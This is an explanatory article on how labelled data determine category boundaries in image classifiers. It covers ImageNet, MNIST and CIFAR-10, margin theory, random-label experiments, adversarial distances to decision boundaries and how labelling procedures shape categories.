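# How labelled data sets category boundaries in image classifiers, and when a classification task counts as solved

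## Learning a category from examples instead of a definition

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns the name of a category, such as "cat", "truck" or "balloon". Course notes from Seoul National University describe the task as giving an image one label from a fixed set of categories. Photo search relies on such programs, and by the late 1990s a classifier of handwritten characters was helping to read millions of bank cheques a day. Programmers fit a modern classifier to images that people have labelled, instead of giving it a definition of each category, and the labels determine where one category stops and the next begins. They then judge the classifier by how often it gives the expected label for test images that were not used in the fitting. A high score often leads people to claim that the task is solved, but whether it supports that claim depends on what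 the labels and the test images contain.

### Why hand-written rules gave way

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue. A photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has 1,440,000 numbers, and any rule that separates cats from dogs has to work from these alone. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a lecture at the University of Washington, notes that a programmer can write out the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat.

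A programmer trying to define a cat by rules might start with pointed ears. The programmer must then describe an ear as an arrangement of edges, and an edge as a jump in brightness between neighbouring pixels. But all the pixel values change when the camera moves a little or the light changes. A cat that is curled up or half hidden by tall grass may show no ears, and many dogs have pointed ears too. Each exception requires another clause in the rule, and that clause also depends on edges that may not appear in the image.

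Researchers nevertheless spent some four decades on descriptions of shape. Mundy, who took part in this work, recounts its history in *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*. L. G. Roberts wrote an early program for the "blocks world", scenes of flat-faced solids on a plain background. It found edges, fitted straight lines to them, grouped the lines into corners and checked whether a stored solid, seen from some viewpoint, would produce that drawing. The program needed a complete three-dimensional description of each solid, which is easy to supply for a simple shape such as a wedge. Thomas Binford introduced the generalized cylinder to describe curved objects. It is the shape swept out by a cross-section that changes as it moves along a curved axis, and it describes a cup or a coffee pot well. Rodney Brooks's ACRONYM system recognised objects from the arrangement of such parts.

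Much of the difficulty lay in getting from pixels to parts. If light strikes a block from midway between the directions in which two adjoining faces point, both faces are equally bright and the edge between them does not appear in the image. Foliage causes the opposite problem, producing many edges that belong to no stored model. Dickinson, in *The Evolution of Object Categorization and the Challenge of Image Abstraction*, describes how researchers in the 1970s simplified the pictures by removing surface markings from the objects, controlling the lighting and clearing away clutter. In the 1980s they changed the models instead, giving the program the exact geometry of a single object. This worked on real industrial parts, but it set aside the problem of recognising a category, because exact geometry fits only one particular object. Mundy's system from this period found aircraft at airfields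 with 99% accuracy. When he loosened the tolerance for a match, it also reported aircraft that were not there, partly because the borders of a bright pavement happened to fit the edges of the wings.

Shree Nayar's system, SLAM, compressed photographs of each object taken from many angles and under many kinds of light. It then matched a new picture to the nearest stored appearance, so nobody had to describe the object's shape. Around 1996 researchers compared SLAM with a geometric system on rotationally symmetric objects and were surprised to find no clear winner. Both did badly when something hid a large part of the object. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain the change of method. According to Mundy, researchers were impressed that SLAM could learn a usable model of any object automatically.

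LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) made a similar case for handwriting in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. They argued that natural data vary too much for anyone to build an accurate recogniser entirely by hand, and that a designer who hand-crafts the features has to start again with each new problem. Faster machines, larger databases and better learning methods had made it possible to rely more on learning from data. Mundy still expected geometry to regain its place before long, but it has not done so in the classification of photographs. From 2012 until the contest ended in 2017, neural networks fitted to labelled images won the yearly classification contest on ImageNet, the large image collection described below.

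### Labelled examples, test sets and accuracy

Krishna divides the learning approach into three steps: collect images and labels, train a classifier on them, and evaluate the classifier on new images. A labelled example is an image paired with the category name that the labelling procedure assigned to it. The examples used to train the classifier make up the training set.

The simplest classifier of this kind, the nearest-neighbour classifier, stores the whole training set. To label a new image, it compares the image with each stored one by adding up the differences between corresponding pixel values, then returns the label of the stored image with the smallest total. It contains no description of a cat, so its answer depends entirely on which images it has stored and how they are labelled. If one stored image is mislabelled, every new image that is closer to it than to any other stored image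 gets its wrong label.

The same classifier shows why a score on the training set means little. Each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so the classifier gets all of them right (unless two identical images carry different labels), however badly it does elsewhere. LeCun and colleagues took the error rate in the field, where people would actually use the system, as the relevant measure. Researchers estimate it on a test set: labelled examples that share no image with the training set. The gap between the two error rates, according to the theoretical and experimental work that LeCun and colleagues cite, shrinks approximately as

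E_test − E_train = k (h / P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, h measures the "effective capacity" of the classifier (roughly, how complicated a division of the inputs it can represent), α lies between 0.5 and 1, and k is a constant. Four times as many training examples thus reduce the gap to somewhere between a half and a quarter of its size. The formula presupposes that the training and test images come from the same source. It gives no assurance about images from anywhere else.

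Accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's answer matches the label. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first choice, while top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if its label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The more lenient measure makes sense when a photograph shows several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, but the label names only one of them. Both measure agreement with the label, even when the label is wrong.

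Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled test images with a scoring rule. Three benchmarks recur throughout the literature.

*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey values. The digits come from two collections of the American standards agency NIST. NIST had intended the first, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the second, written by high-school students, for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise, so results would have depended on which collection was used for training and which for testing. LeCun and Cortes mixed the two and made sure that no writer appeared in both the training and the test set. A linear classifier, which computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values,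 misread 12% of the test digits in 1998. By 2010 the best neural network on their list misread 0.35%, or 35 digits.

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, including cat, dog, automobile and truck. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which produce images, and researchers later adopted it widely as a benchmark for classification. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per category. In the simplest file format, each labelled example is a row of 3,073 numbers, one for the label (0 to 9) and 3,072 for the 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. Krizhevsky also specifies that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

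The full ImageNet collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In most research, "ImageNet" refers to the subset used for the yearly contest, whose 1,000 categories have stayed the same since 2012. This subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label, which paid online workers confirmed by vote. No category contains another, but many are similar. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, for example, where an older benchmark had a single category "dog". Validation images are ordinarily used to choose a classifier's settings before the final test, but the organisers withheld the test labels, so researchers came to report most ImageNet results on the validation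 images instead. One percentage point of accuracy on the validation set corresponds to 500 images.

### Definition and resemblance

Fitting a program to examples makes sense only on a certain view of what a category is. On an older view, a category has a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. A triangle, for example, is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Only figures with all these features are triangles, and a long thin one is as much a triangle as any other. The geometric recognition programs took this approach, with some tolerance for measurement error.

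Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether everyday words work by definition. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asked what board games, card games, ball games and children's ring games all have in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Some need skill and others luck. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities but no feature common to all games. He compared these similarities to the resemblances within a family, where some members share a build and others share an eye colour or a way of walking. On this account, a new activity counts as a game because it is sufficiently like things that people already call games.

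The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested the idea in experiments. In one, published with Carolyn Mervis in 1975, students listed the attributes of twenty members of each of six categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Rosch and Mervis then scored each member by how widely the other members shared its attributes. Few attributes applied to all twenty members of a category. The highest-scoring members were largely those that other people had rated as the best examples, and the correlation between scores and ratings was above 0.8 in every category. How good an example something is of its category is called its typicality. A chair, for instance, is a more typical piece of furniture than a telephone. A category whose members vary in typicality can still have a definition. People may well find 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although both meet the definition equally. But nobody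 has a comparable definition of furniture or cats in terms of what a camera records. Dickinson similarly points out that in most categories, two members may well have no local visual feature in common.

A trained classifier clearly resembles the second account. Its programmers supply examples rather than conditions for membership, and it scores each image for each category, so one cat can get a higher "cat" score than another. But the labels have no degrees. An ordinary tabby and a hairless cat that people hesitate over both enter the training set as "cat", so any difference between their scores has to come from the images and the fitting of the model.

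A classifier's measure of similarity may also differ from a person's. Dickinson recalls a sculpture in Prague that he recognised at once as two seated figures, although hardly any detail of its surface resembles a human body. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels cannot detect that kind of likeness. Krishna shows a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift. More elaborate classifiers learn a better measure of similarity during training, but that measure is still fitted to the labels, and its agreement with human judgement needs to be tested.

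People and classifiers differ most clearly in how they handle things that belong to no listed category. Rosch's students could have answered that a telephone is neither a fruit nor furniture. A standard classifier computes a score for each listed category and returns the one with the highest score, so it always picks something on the list. A CIFAR-10 classifier given a picture of a pickup truck, which the dataset's makers left out of both vehicle categories, will still return one of the ten names, as it will for a bowl of soup or a grid of random numbers. LeCun and colleagues met this problem in programs that cut a line of handwriting into separate characters. A bad cut can leave the right half of a 4, and they asked whether a person should label it as a 1 or as a non-character. A classifier can give the second answer only if "non-character" is one of its categories.

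Designers can let a program reject every category on its list. The University at Buffalo's *Passive 3-D Object Recognition* describes a program that compares an object with a stored archetype of each class and accepts the best match only above a preset threshold. Below that threshold, the program may answer "none of these" if its designer included that option. A threshold on a trained classifier's scores works similarly but is less reliable, because the training set contained only images that belonged to a listed category, and training did not determine how high the scores would be for noise. Krishna notes that classifiers today can handle an open-ended set of categories. When users type in the candidate names, they can easily change the list, but a program that always returns the best match still has to choose one of them.

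Every test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet has a label from the dataset's list, so a classifier loses no accuracy on the standard tests for being unable to answer "none of these".

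## How training places the boundary between categories

A standard classifier calculates a score for each category from the pixel values and from adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, which give answers no better than guesses, and changes them in many small steps to raise the score of each training image's labelled category relative to the others. The boundary between two categories, such as cats and dogs, is where the trained classifier's scores for the two are equal. The labels affect this boundary only through the weights, and no training step refers to it directly.

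### Scores, probabilities and loss

A linear classifier computes each score as a single weighted sum of the pixel values, plus a constant. A neural network has layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer usually computes the category scores as weighted sums of its inputs, which researchers call features.

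Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s_k is the score of category k, and K is the number of categories. Suppose a photograph scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. People call these numbers probabilities, although so far they are only rescaled scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The highest score always gets the highest probability, so softmax never changes the classifier's first choice.

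The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. For one image, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the labelled category. The loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41 if the label is "cat", 1.41 if it is "dog", and 2.41 if it is "truck". It falls to zero as the labelled category's probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The goal of training is to make the average loss over the training set small.

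Accuracy would be a poor guide for adjusting the weights. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the classifier's first choice for every image the same, so accuracy stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction to adjust them. The loss, however, changes slightly with almost any change in the weights.

Gradient descent uses these small changes. For each weight, it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves the weight the opposite way:

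new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to a category's score is the category's probability, minus 1 if it is the labelled category. For the photograph labelled "cat", the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. If gradient descent could change the scores directly, one step with η = 1 would change them from 2, 1 and 0 to 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090. The probability of "cat" would rise to 0.772 and the loss would drop to 0.26. If the same photograph had been labelled "dog", the step would have produced scores of 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the classifier's first choice would have switched to dog.

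Each training step changes the weights, which all images share. In a linear classifier, a step on an image labelled "cat" adds a fraction of the image's pixel values to the weights for "cat" and subtracts smaller fractions from the weights for the other categories. Any other image with bright pixels in the same places then scores higher for "cat" too, so the label on one photograph affects how the classifier treats others. In a neural network, the backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes layer by layer, from the last to the first. Programmers usually compute each step from a small random batch of images, a method called stochastic gradient descent, and go through the whole training set many times. Each pass is called an epoch.

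### How a single label moves the boundary

The decision boundary between two categories is the set of inputs for which their scores are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write it as

B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

where f_i(x) is the score of category i for the image x. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, add that no other category may score higher, because a tie for second place does not affect the answer. With two categories, both probabilities on the boundary are 0.5. With three, they might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

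For CIFAR-10 photographs, the boundary is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. For a simpler, one-dimensional example, suppose a program reduces each photograph to a single number x, such as the length of the animal's muzzle. The training set has two cats, at 1 and 2, and two dogs, at 4 and 5. A linear classifier computes the dog score minus the cat score as wx + b, so its boundary lies at x = −b/w. Any boundary between 2 and 4 classifies all four animals correctly, but a boundary at 2.1 would classify a new animal at 3.5 as a dog, while one at 3.9 would classify it as a cat.

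One way to choose among the possible boundaries is to take the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. That boundary is at 3, halfway between the cat at 2 and the dog at 4, with a margin of 1. Relabelling the animal at 4 as a cat moves the boundary to 4.5, halfway between that animal and the dog at 5. The images are unchanged, but the classifier now labels every new animal between 3 and 4.5 a cat. Adding a dog at 3 to the original four animals instead moves the boundary to 2.5. Removing both the cat at 1 and the dog at 5 from the original set would leave the boundary at 3.

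Relabelling the dog at 5 as a cat instead leaves cats at 1, 2 and 5 and a dog at 4, so no single cut-off separates the two categories. A linear classifier will get at least one animal wrong. A more flexible classifier can fit all four labels by placing a second boundary at 4.5 and classifying everything beyond it as a cat. The effect of one odd label therefore depends on which boundaries the classifier can form.

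### When gradient descent finds the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on cross-entropy loss tends to the widest-margin solution, even though the formula for the loss does not contain the margin. This holds from any starting weights, provided that the classifier is linear, some linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, and the steps are small enough.

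This happens because the loss can keep falling after every training example is on its correct side. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary in place but pushes the probability of each correct label closer to 1, which lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, examples far from the boundary come to have almost no influence compared with the nearest ones. With w = 5 and b = −15, the boundary is at 3, and the dog at 4 has a loss of 0.0067, while the dog at 5 has a loss of 0.000045. The nearer dog has almost 150 times as much influence on the score difference. If the boundary were closer to the cat at 2 than to the dog at 4, the cat would have the larger loss, and the next training steps would push the boundary away from it.

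The theorem treats w and b together, so gradient descent tends to the smallest value of w² + b² that still gives every example a score difference of at least 1 in the right direction. For the three sets of animals above, this gives boundaries at exactly 3, 4.5 and 2.5. For a single cat at −1 and a single dog at 9, it gives a boundary at 1, although the midpoint is 4. The choice of zero on the measuring scale can therefore affect where the boundary goes.

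Convergence is also very slow. The remaining distance to the widest-margin direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, and can look negligible while the boundary is still moving. Soudry and colleagues observed something similar when they used CIFAR-10 to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the error on images held out from training fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on the held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose because larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

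The theorem does not fully carry over to the networks in common use. Many programmers train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight separately. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam fitted all the training examples but had not reached the widest-margin boundary after two million epochs. Deep networks are a larger problem because training changes the features as well as the last layer. The theorem applies to the last layer only if the features stop changing and a linear boundary can separate the classes using those features.

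Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that as the training loss goes to zero, a network's last layer roughly approaches the boundary with the widest margin between categories. They trained networks on two categories at a time from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using only two features so that they could draw the result. They compared the last layer's boundary with that of a support vector machine, which computes the widest-margin boundary directly, and the two ran in nearly the same direction. The argument assumes that the earlier layers have more or less settled by then, which the tests on a few pairs of categories make plausible but not certain.

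Even if this holds generally, the margin is widest between the features, not the images. Suppose the earlier layers turn the muzzle length x into x². The nearest cat and dog, at 2 and 4, then have features of 4 and 16. The boundary falls at their midpoint, 10, which corresponds to a muzzle length of 3.16 instead of 3. A network with millions of weights can distort distances far more, and training determines how. Soudry and colleagues concluded that it was not yet clear how a bias towards certain weights translates into a bias towards certain boundaries in such networks.

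### Where unlimited labels would put the boundary

The widest-margin result describes a few examples that a boundary can separate cleanly. The loss has a different consequence when labels are unlimited and labellers disagree. Imagine that a very large number of people label the same photograph, and a share q of them answer "cat" while the rest answer "dog". If the classifier gives "cat" the probability p, its average loss on this photograph is

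L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of L with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is smallest when p equals q. If 70% of labellers answer "cat", a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. The loss is 0.693 for a classifier that gives "cat" 0.5, and 0.765 for one that gives it 0.9, although the latter has the same first choice as the classifier that gives it 0.7.

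With unlimited labels, a classifier flexible enough to set the probabilities for each photograph separately reaches its lowest loss when it gives each category the probability that a labeller would choose it. With two categories, the boundary lies where both probabilities are 0.5, which is where labellers split evenly. With more than two, it lies where the two most frequent labels are equally frequent. This holds for any group of labellers and any question they answer, so changing either can move the boundary.

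A real training set usually contains no such splits. ImageNet, for example, gives each image one label, so a photograph on which people would divide 60 to 40 is treated in training as a certain case of one category. A classifier can learn about the disagreement only from similar photographs that have different labels. Suppose that labellers would split evenly over an animal with a muzzle length of 3.4. The labels on the four animals in the example don't reflect this, and the widest-margin boundary lies at 3. Adding many more labelled animals between 2 and 4 would move the boundary towards 3.4, but no single cut-off would fit all their labels, so the widest-margin theorem would no longer apply.

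### What the labels leave open

The gap between 2 and 4 is small compared with the gaps between labelled examples in a real image collection. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 labelled images, while the number of possible images of that size is about 7,400 digits long. Most possible images look like noise, but even the photographs people might take are far too numerous to label. Something other than the labels therefore has to determine how the classifier treats the images in between.

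Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can fit its training labels perfectly and still fail on new images. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one drawn at random. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels, but its accuracy on the test images was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten categories. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted about 1.2 million random labels (95.20% of them) and scored 0.11% on the test images.

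Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different images with d pixel values each. The first layer places each image at a different point on a line, and the network then computes a function of position on that line that bends just before each image. Each bend affects only the images after it, so one can choose the slopes in order to give every image the required value. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this takes 103,072 weights. With 123,072 weights, a network could match all 50,000 training labels and give wrong answers for all 10,000 test images (provided no image appears in both sets), so matching the training labels does not guarantee correct answers on other images.

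This undermines an older explanation of why classifiers succeed on new images. In the formula that LeCun and colleagues cited, the gap between test and training error is small when the classifier's capacity is small compared with the number of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could represent only a simple range of functions, their training and test errors would have to be close. With random labels the test error must be high, so the training error would have been high too. It was nearly zero, so the networks are not simple in this sense, yet they do well on new images when trained with true labels.

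Another possible explanation is regularisation, a set of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely. One of them, weight decay, penalises large weights. Regularisation helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that it cannot be the main reason. When they switched off all these methods on ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. They also considered whether gradient descent itself favours solutions with small weights, as it does in some linear models. But small weights alone do not identify the better boundary. In a simpler classifier of MNIST digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

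Training a network repeatedly shows more directly where the labels leave the boundary undetermined. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* that chance enters through the starting weights, the order of the batches and even the timing of parallel computations. Two runs can reach the same test accuracy with different boundaries. Two networks that are each right on 95% of the test images may be wrong on the same 5%, or they may give different answers on as many as 10%.

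Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how closely the boundaries agree between training runs. They took three CIFAR-10 images at a time, which define a plane whose points are mixtures of those images. They then compared two networks' answers at 2,500 points in each of 500 such planes. Two runs of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, agreed on 83.74% of the points when trained with stochastic gradient descent. Two runs of a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, agreed on 75.13%.

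The ResNet-18 networks had an average test accuracy of 95.30%, but two of them still disagreed on about one mixture in six. The mixtures are not ordinary photographs, so the figure does not predict how often the networks would disagree on those. It shows that the same images and labels, used with the same type of network, do not determine the category for a good part of the space between the images. Repeated runs still agreed far more than they would by chance, and wider convolutional networks, which compute more features in each layer, were even more consistent.

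The differences between types of network were larger. Convolutional networks of different designs divided the planes in similar ways, while the vision transformer and two other types each divided them differently. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The first half of that claim is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. The transformer scored 75.49%, so the two networks must have given different answers on at least 19.8% of the test images. The transformer's lower accuracy may explain part of the difference in boundaries.

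In the same experiments, Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths. In a network just wide enough to fit nearly all the labels, the regions broke into many fragments that changed from run to run, and the mislabelled images lay barely inside regions of their wrong category. At the standard width the boundaries were smooth again, and each mislabelled image in the plotted planes sat in the middle of its own region. These regions are the many-dimensional version of the second boundary in the muzzle example. As the networks became wider, the regions around mislabelled images grew, but the error on correctly labelled test images fell, so a region can extend far from a mislabelled image and still contain few test images.

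### How close the boundary lies to ordinary images

Some images lie much closer to the boundary between two categories than others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes, then searched for the nearest point to each image at which the two classes had equal probability. They simplified the images first, so their distances are not comparable with those from other networks. One image was 0.178 from the boundary and another was 2.14, about twelve times as far. The boundary was strongly curved, but the correctly classified test ships lay in one connected region. For 89% of pairs of these ships, the straight line between them stayed inside the region, and the remaining pairs could be joined by a path through other ships.

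Paiton and colleagues chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per category, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would move it across a boundary, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They did this for two convolutional designs, each trained in two ways. Ordinary training used unaltered images, while adversarial training added images altered to mislead the network, with their original labels.

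The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each of the 3,072 values by about one step out of 255. Paiton and colleagues report the following accuracies after a change along the closest direction found.

| Length of change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
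|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.33% |

The boundary was close in other directions too. Along the tenth direction, a change of length 0.25 cut the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 10.48%. The boundary was also usually close along random combinations of the directions the researchers had found. They take this as evidence that misclassified images near a photograph are not rare pockets or the tips of sharp spikes. Their search could miss a closer point on the boundary, so the true distances can only be the same or smaller. But 50 directions are a small part of 3,072, and the search deliberately looked for the worst ones.

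Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than four percentage points. It also changed which categories lay nearby and, for most categories, increased the variety of these neighbours. The boundary's distance and curvature depended much more on whether training was ordinary or adversarial than on the network's design or test accuracy. The comparison uses four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained once, although the researchers repeated the training five times on MNIST and found little variation.

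This may still be compatible with the finding of Somepalli and colleagues that the type of network makes a visible difference, because they measured where the regions lie, and two boundaries can be equally far from an image in different directions. Both designs that Paiton and colleagues used were also convolutional, and convolutional networks had divided the planes in similar ways in the earlier study.

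With unlimited labels, the boundary would run where people are evenly divided. Changing each pixel value in a photograph by one step in 255 is often enough to cross the ordinarily trained network's boundary, though few people would be divided over the changed photograph. Adversarial training brings the network's boundary somewhat closer to the one people would draw. Paiton and colleagues describe a ship that the adversarially trained network classified as a car after a change of length 1.12, and a person could make the same mistake at first glance. But a horse that the same network misclassified after a change of length 1.2 was still plainly a horse.

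## How the labelling procedure decides what a category covers

With unlimited labels, a category's boundary would fall where labellers are evenly divided, and that point depends on the question they answer. ImageNet's workers answered yes or no to a label that a web search had already proposed, and many of the dataset's odd categories result from this procedure.

### From a noun to a label

The label "whippet" began as a synset, a WordNet entry that lists synonyms with a short definition, in this case "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England". As Russakovsky and colleagues describe it, ImageNet's makers searched for the words of each synset on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they added longer queries by appending the word for a broader WordNet category if it also appeared in the definition, as in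 "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Every image the search returned already had a proposed label, the synset the query came from. The makers showed the images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia. The workers selected the images that contained a whippet. Their instructions were to ignore clutter and accept partly hidden animals, so that the collection would include varied scenes.

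An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it, but the number of votes needed depended on the category. An image of a Burmese cat might need five workers to agree, while an image of a cat needed far fewer. For each category, at least ten workers voted on an initial random sample of images. The makers used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category, given the votes it received. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this estimate passed a preset threshold.

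Workers could accept an image or leave it out, but they could not give it a different label. If the search for "whippet" returned another slim hound, they could exclude it but not assign it to its own breed, and enough careless votes would label it a whippet. The search term also determined which object the label referred to when a photograph showed several. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, an account of relabelling the whole validation set, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) note that the single label typically comes from the query and often does not name the most prominent object.

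Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%. Later relabelling efforts found far more errors. Part of the difference may come from how a correct label was defined. A photograph of a large desk with a small computer mouse on it is correctly labelled "mouse" if the label only has to name something in the image.

### Judging one label or choosing among several

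Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how much the form of the question affects the labels workers choose. They used 10,000 validation images, ten per category. Because nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, they first collected about 14 possible labels per image from the original label and the five highest-scoring answers of each of ten classifiers. In the CONTAINS task, workers judged each label separately, as in the original procedure, by saying whether the image contained such an object. In the CLASSIFY task, a new group of workers saw side by side the labels that many workers had accepted, usually fewer than five per image. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

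In the CONTAINS task, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one for nearly 40% of the images. Photographs with several objects explain only part of this, because workers often accepted as many as ten labels for what they later described as a single object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees a small terrier and reads the name of one breed has little reason to say no, especially without knowing that the other 23 are on the list. When the labels appeared side by side, workers chose far fewer. Some of that drop comes from the instruction to choose one label per object, which the original procedure lacked.

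In the CLASSIFY task, 2,156 of the 10,000 images were also found to contain objects from more than one category. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the original label. This often happened when the label named something distinctive, such as a pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), but the photograph was mostly of something else, such as a military uniform. Classifiers trained on ImageNet nevertheless gave the original label for such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had learned from the dataset that military uniforms are common in images labelled "pickelhaube", but pickelhaubes are not common in images labelled "military uniform".

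The answers in the CLASSIFY task are also imperfect labels. The workers were not experts, and classifiers supplied most of the labels they chose from. The object they chose as the main one matched the original label for only about 80% of the images, and they confused similar categories, such as dog breeds, more than a classifier did. For similar breeds, a good search result may well be more reliable than the workers who checked it.

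### Asking about features or about a rule

Asking labellers a different question can change the labels, even when the answer to one question should follow logically from the answer to the other. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they took 2,000 images or short texts and collected answers from 20 people per item under each of two conditions.

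In the descriptive condition, people marked which features were present without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever a person had marked at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and marked the features that justified their answer. If judging whether an item broke the rule only required checking for features, both conditions should have produced the same share of violations.

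The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap between conditions was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions on 37.8% of the meals, but on only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which the descriptive labels were divided, verdicts differed significantly on 63.3%.

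People in both conditions had to interpret the same vague words, such as "high" or "large", so vagueness does not explain the gap. Missing context does not explain it either, because people in a third condition judged the features knowing their purpose (for meals, that they should be "healthy and wholesome"), and their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone.

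They then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Under all four codes, the classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it does from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the training items. For comments, where results varied considerably between training runs, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model raised it by 2.1%.

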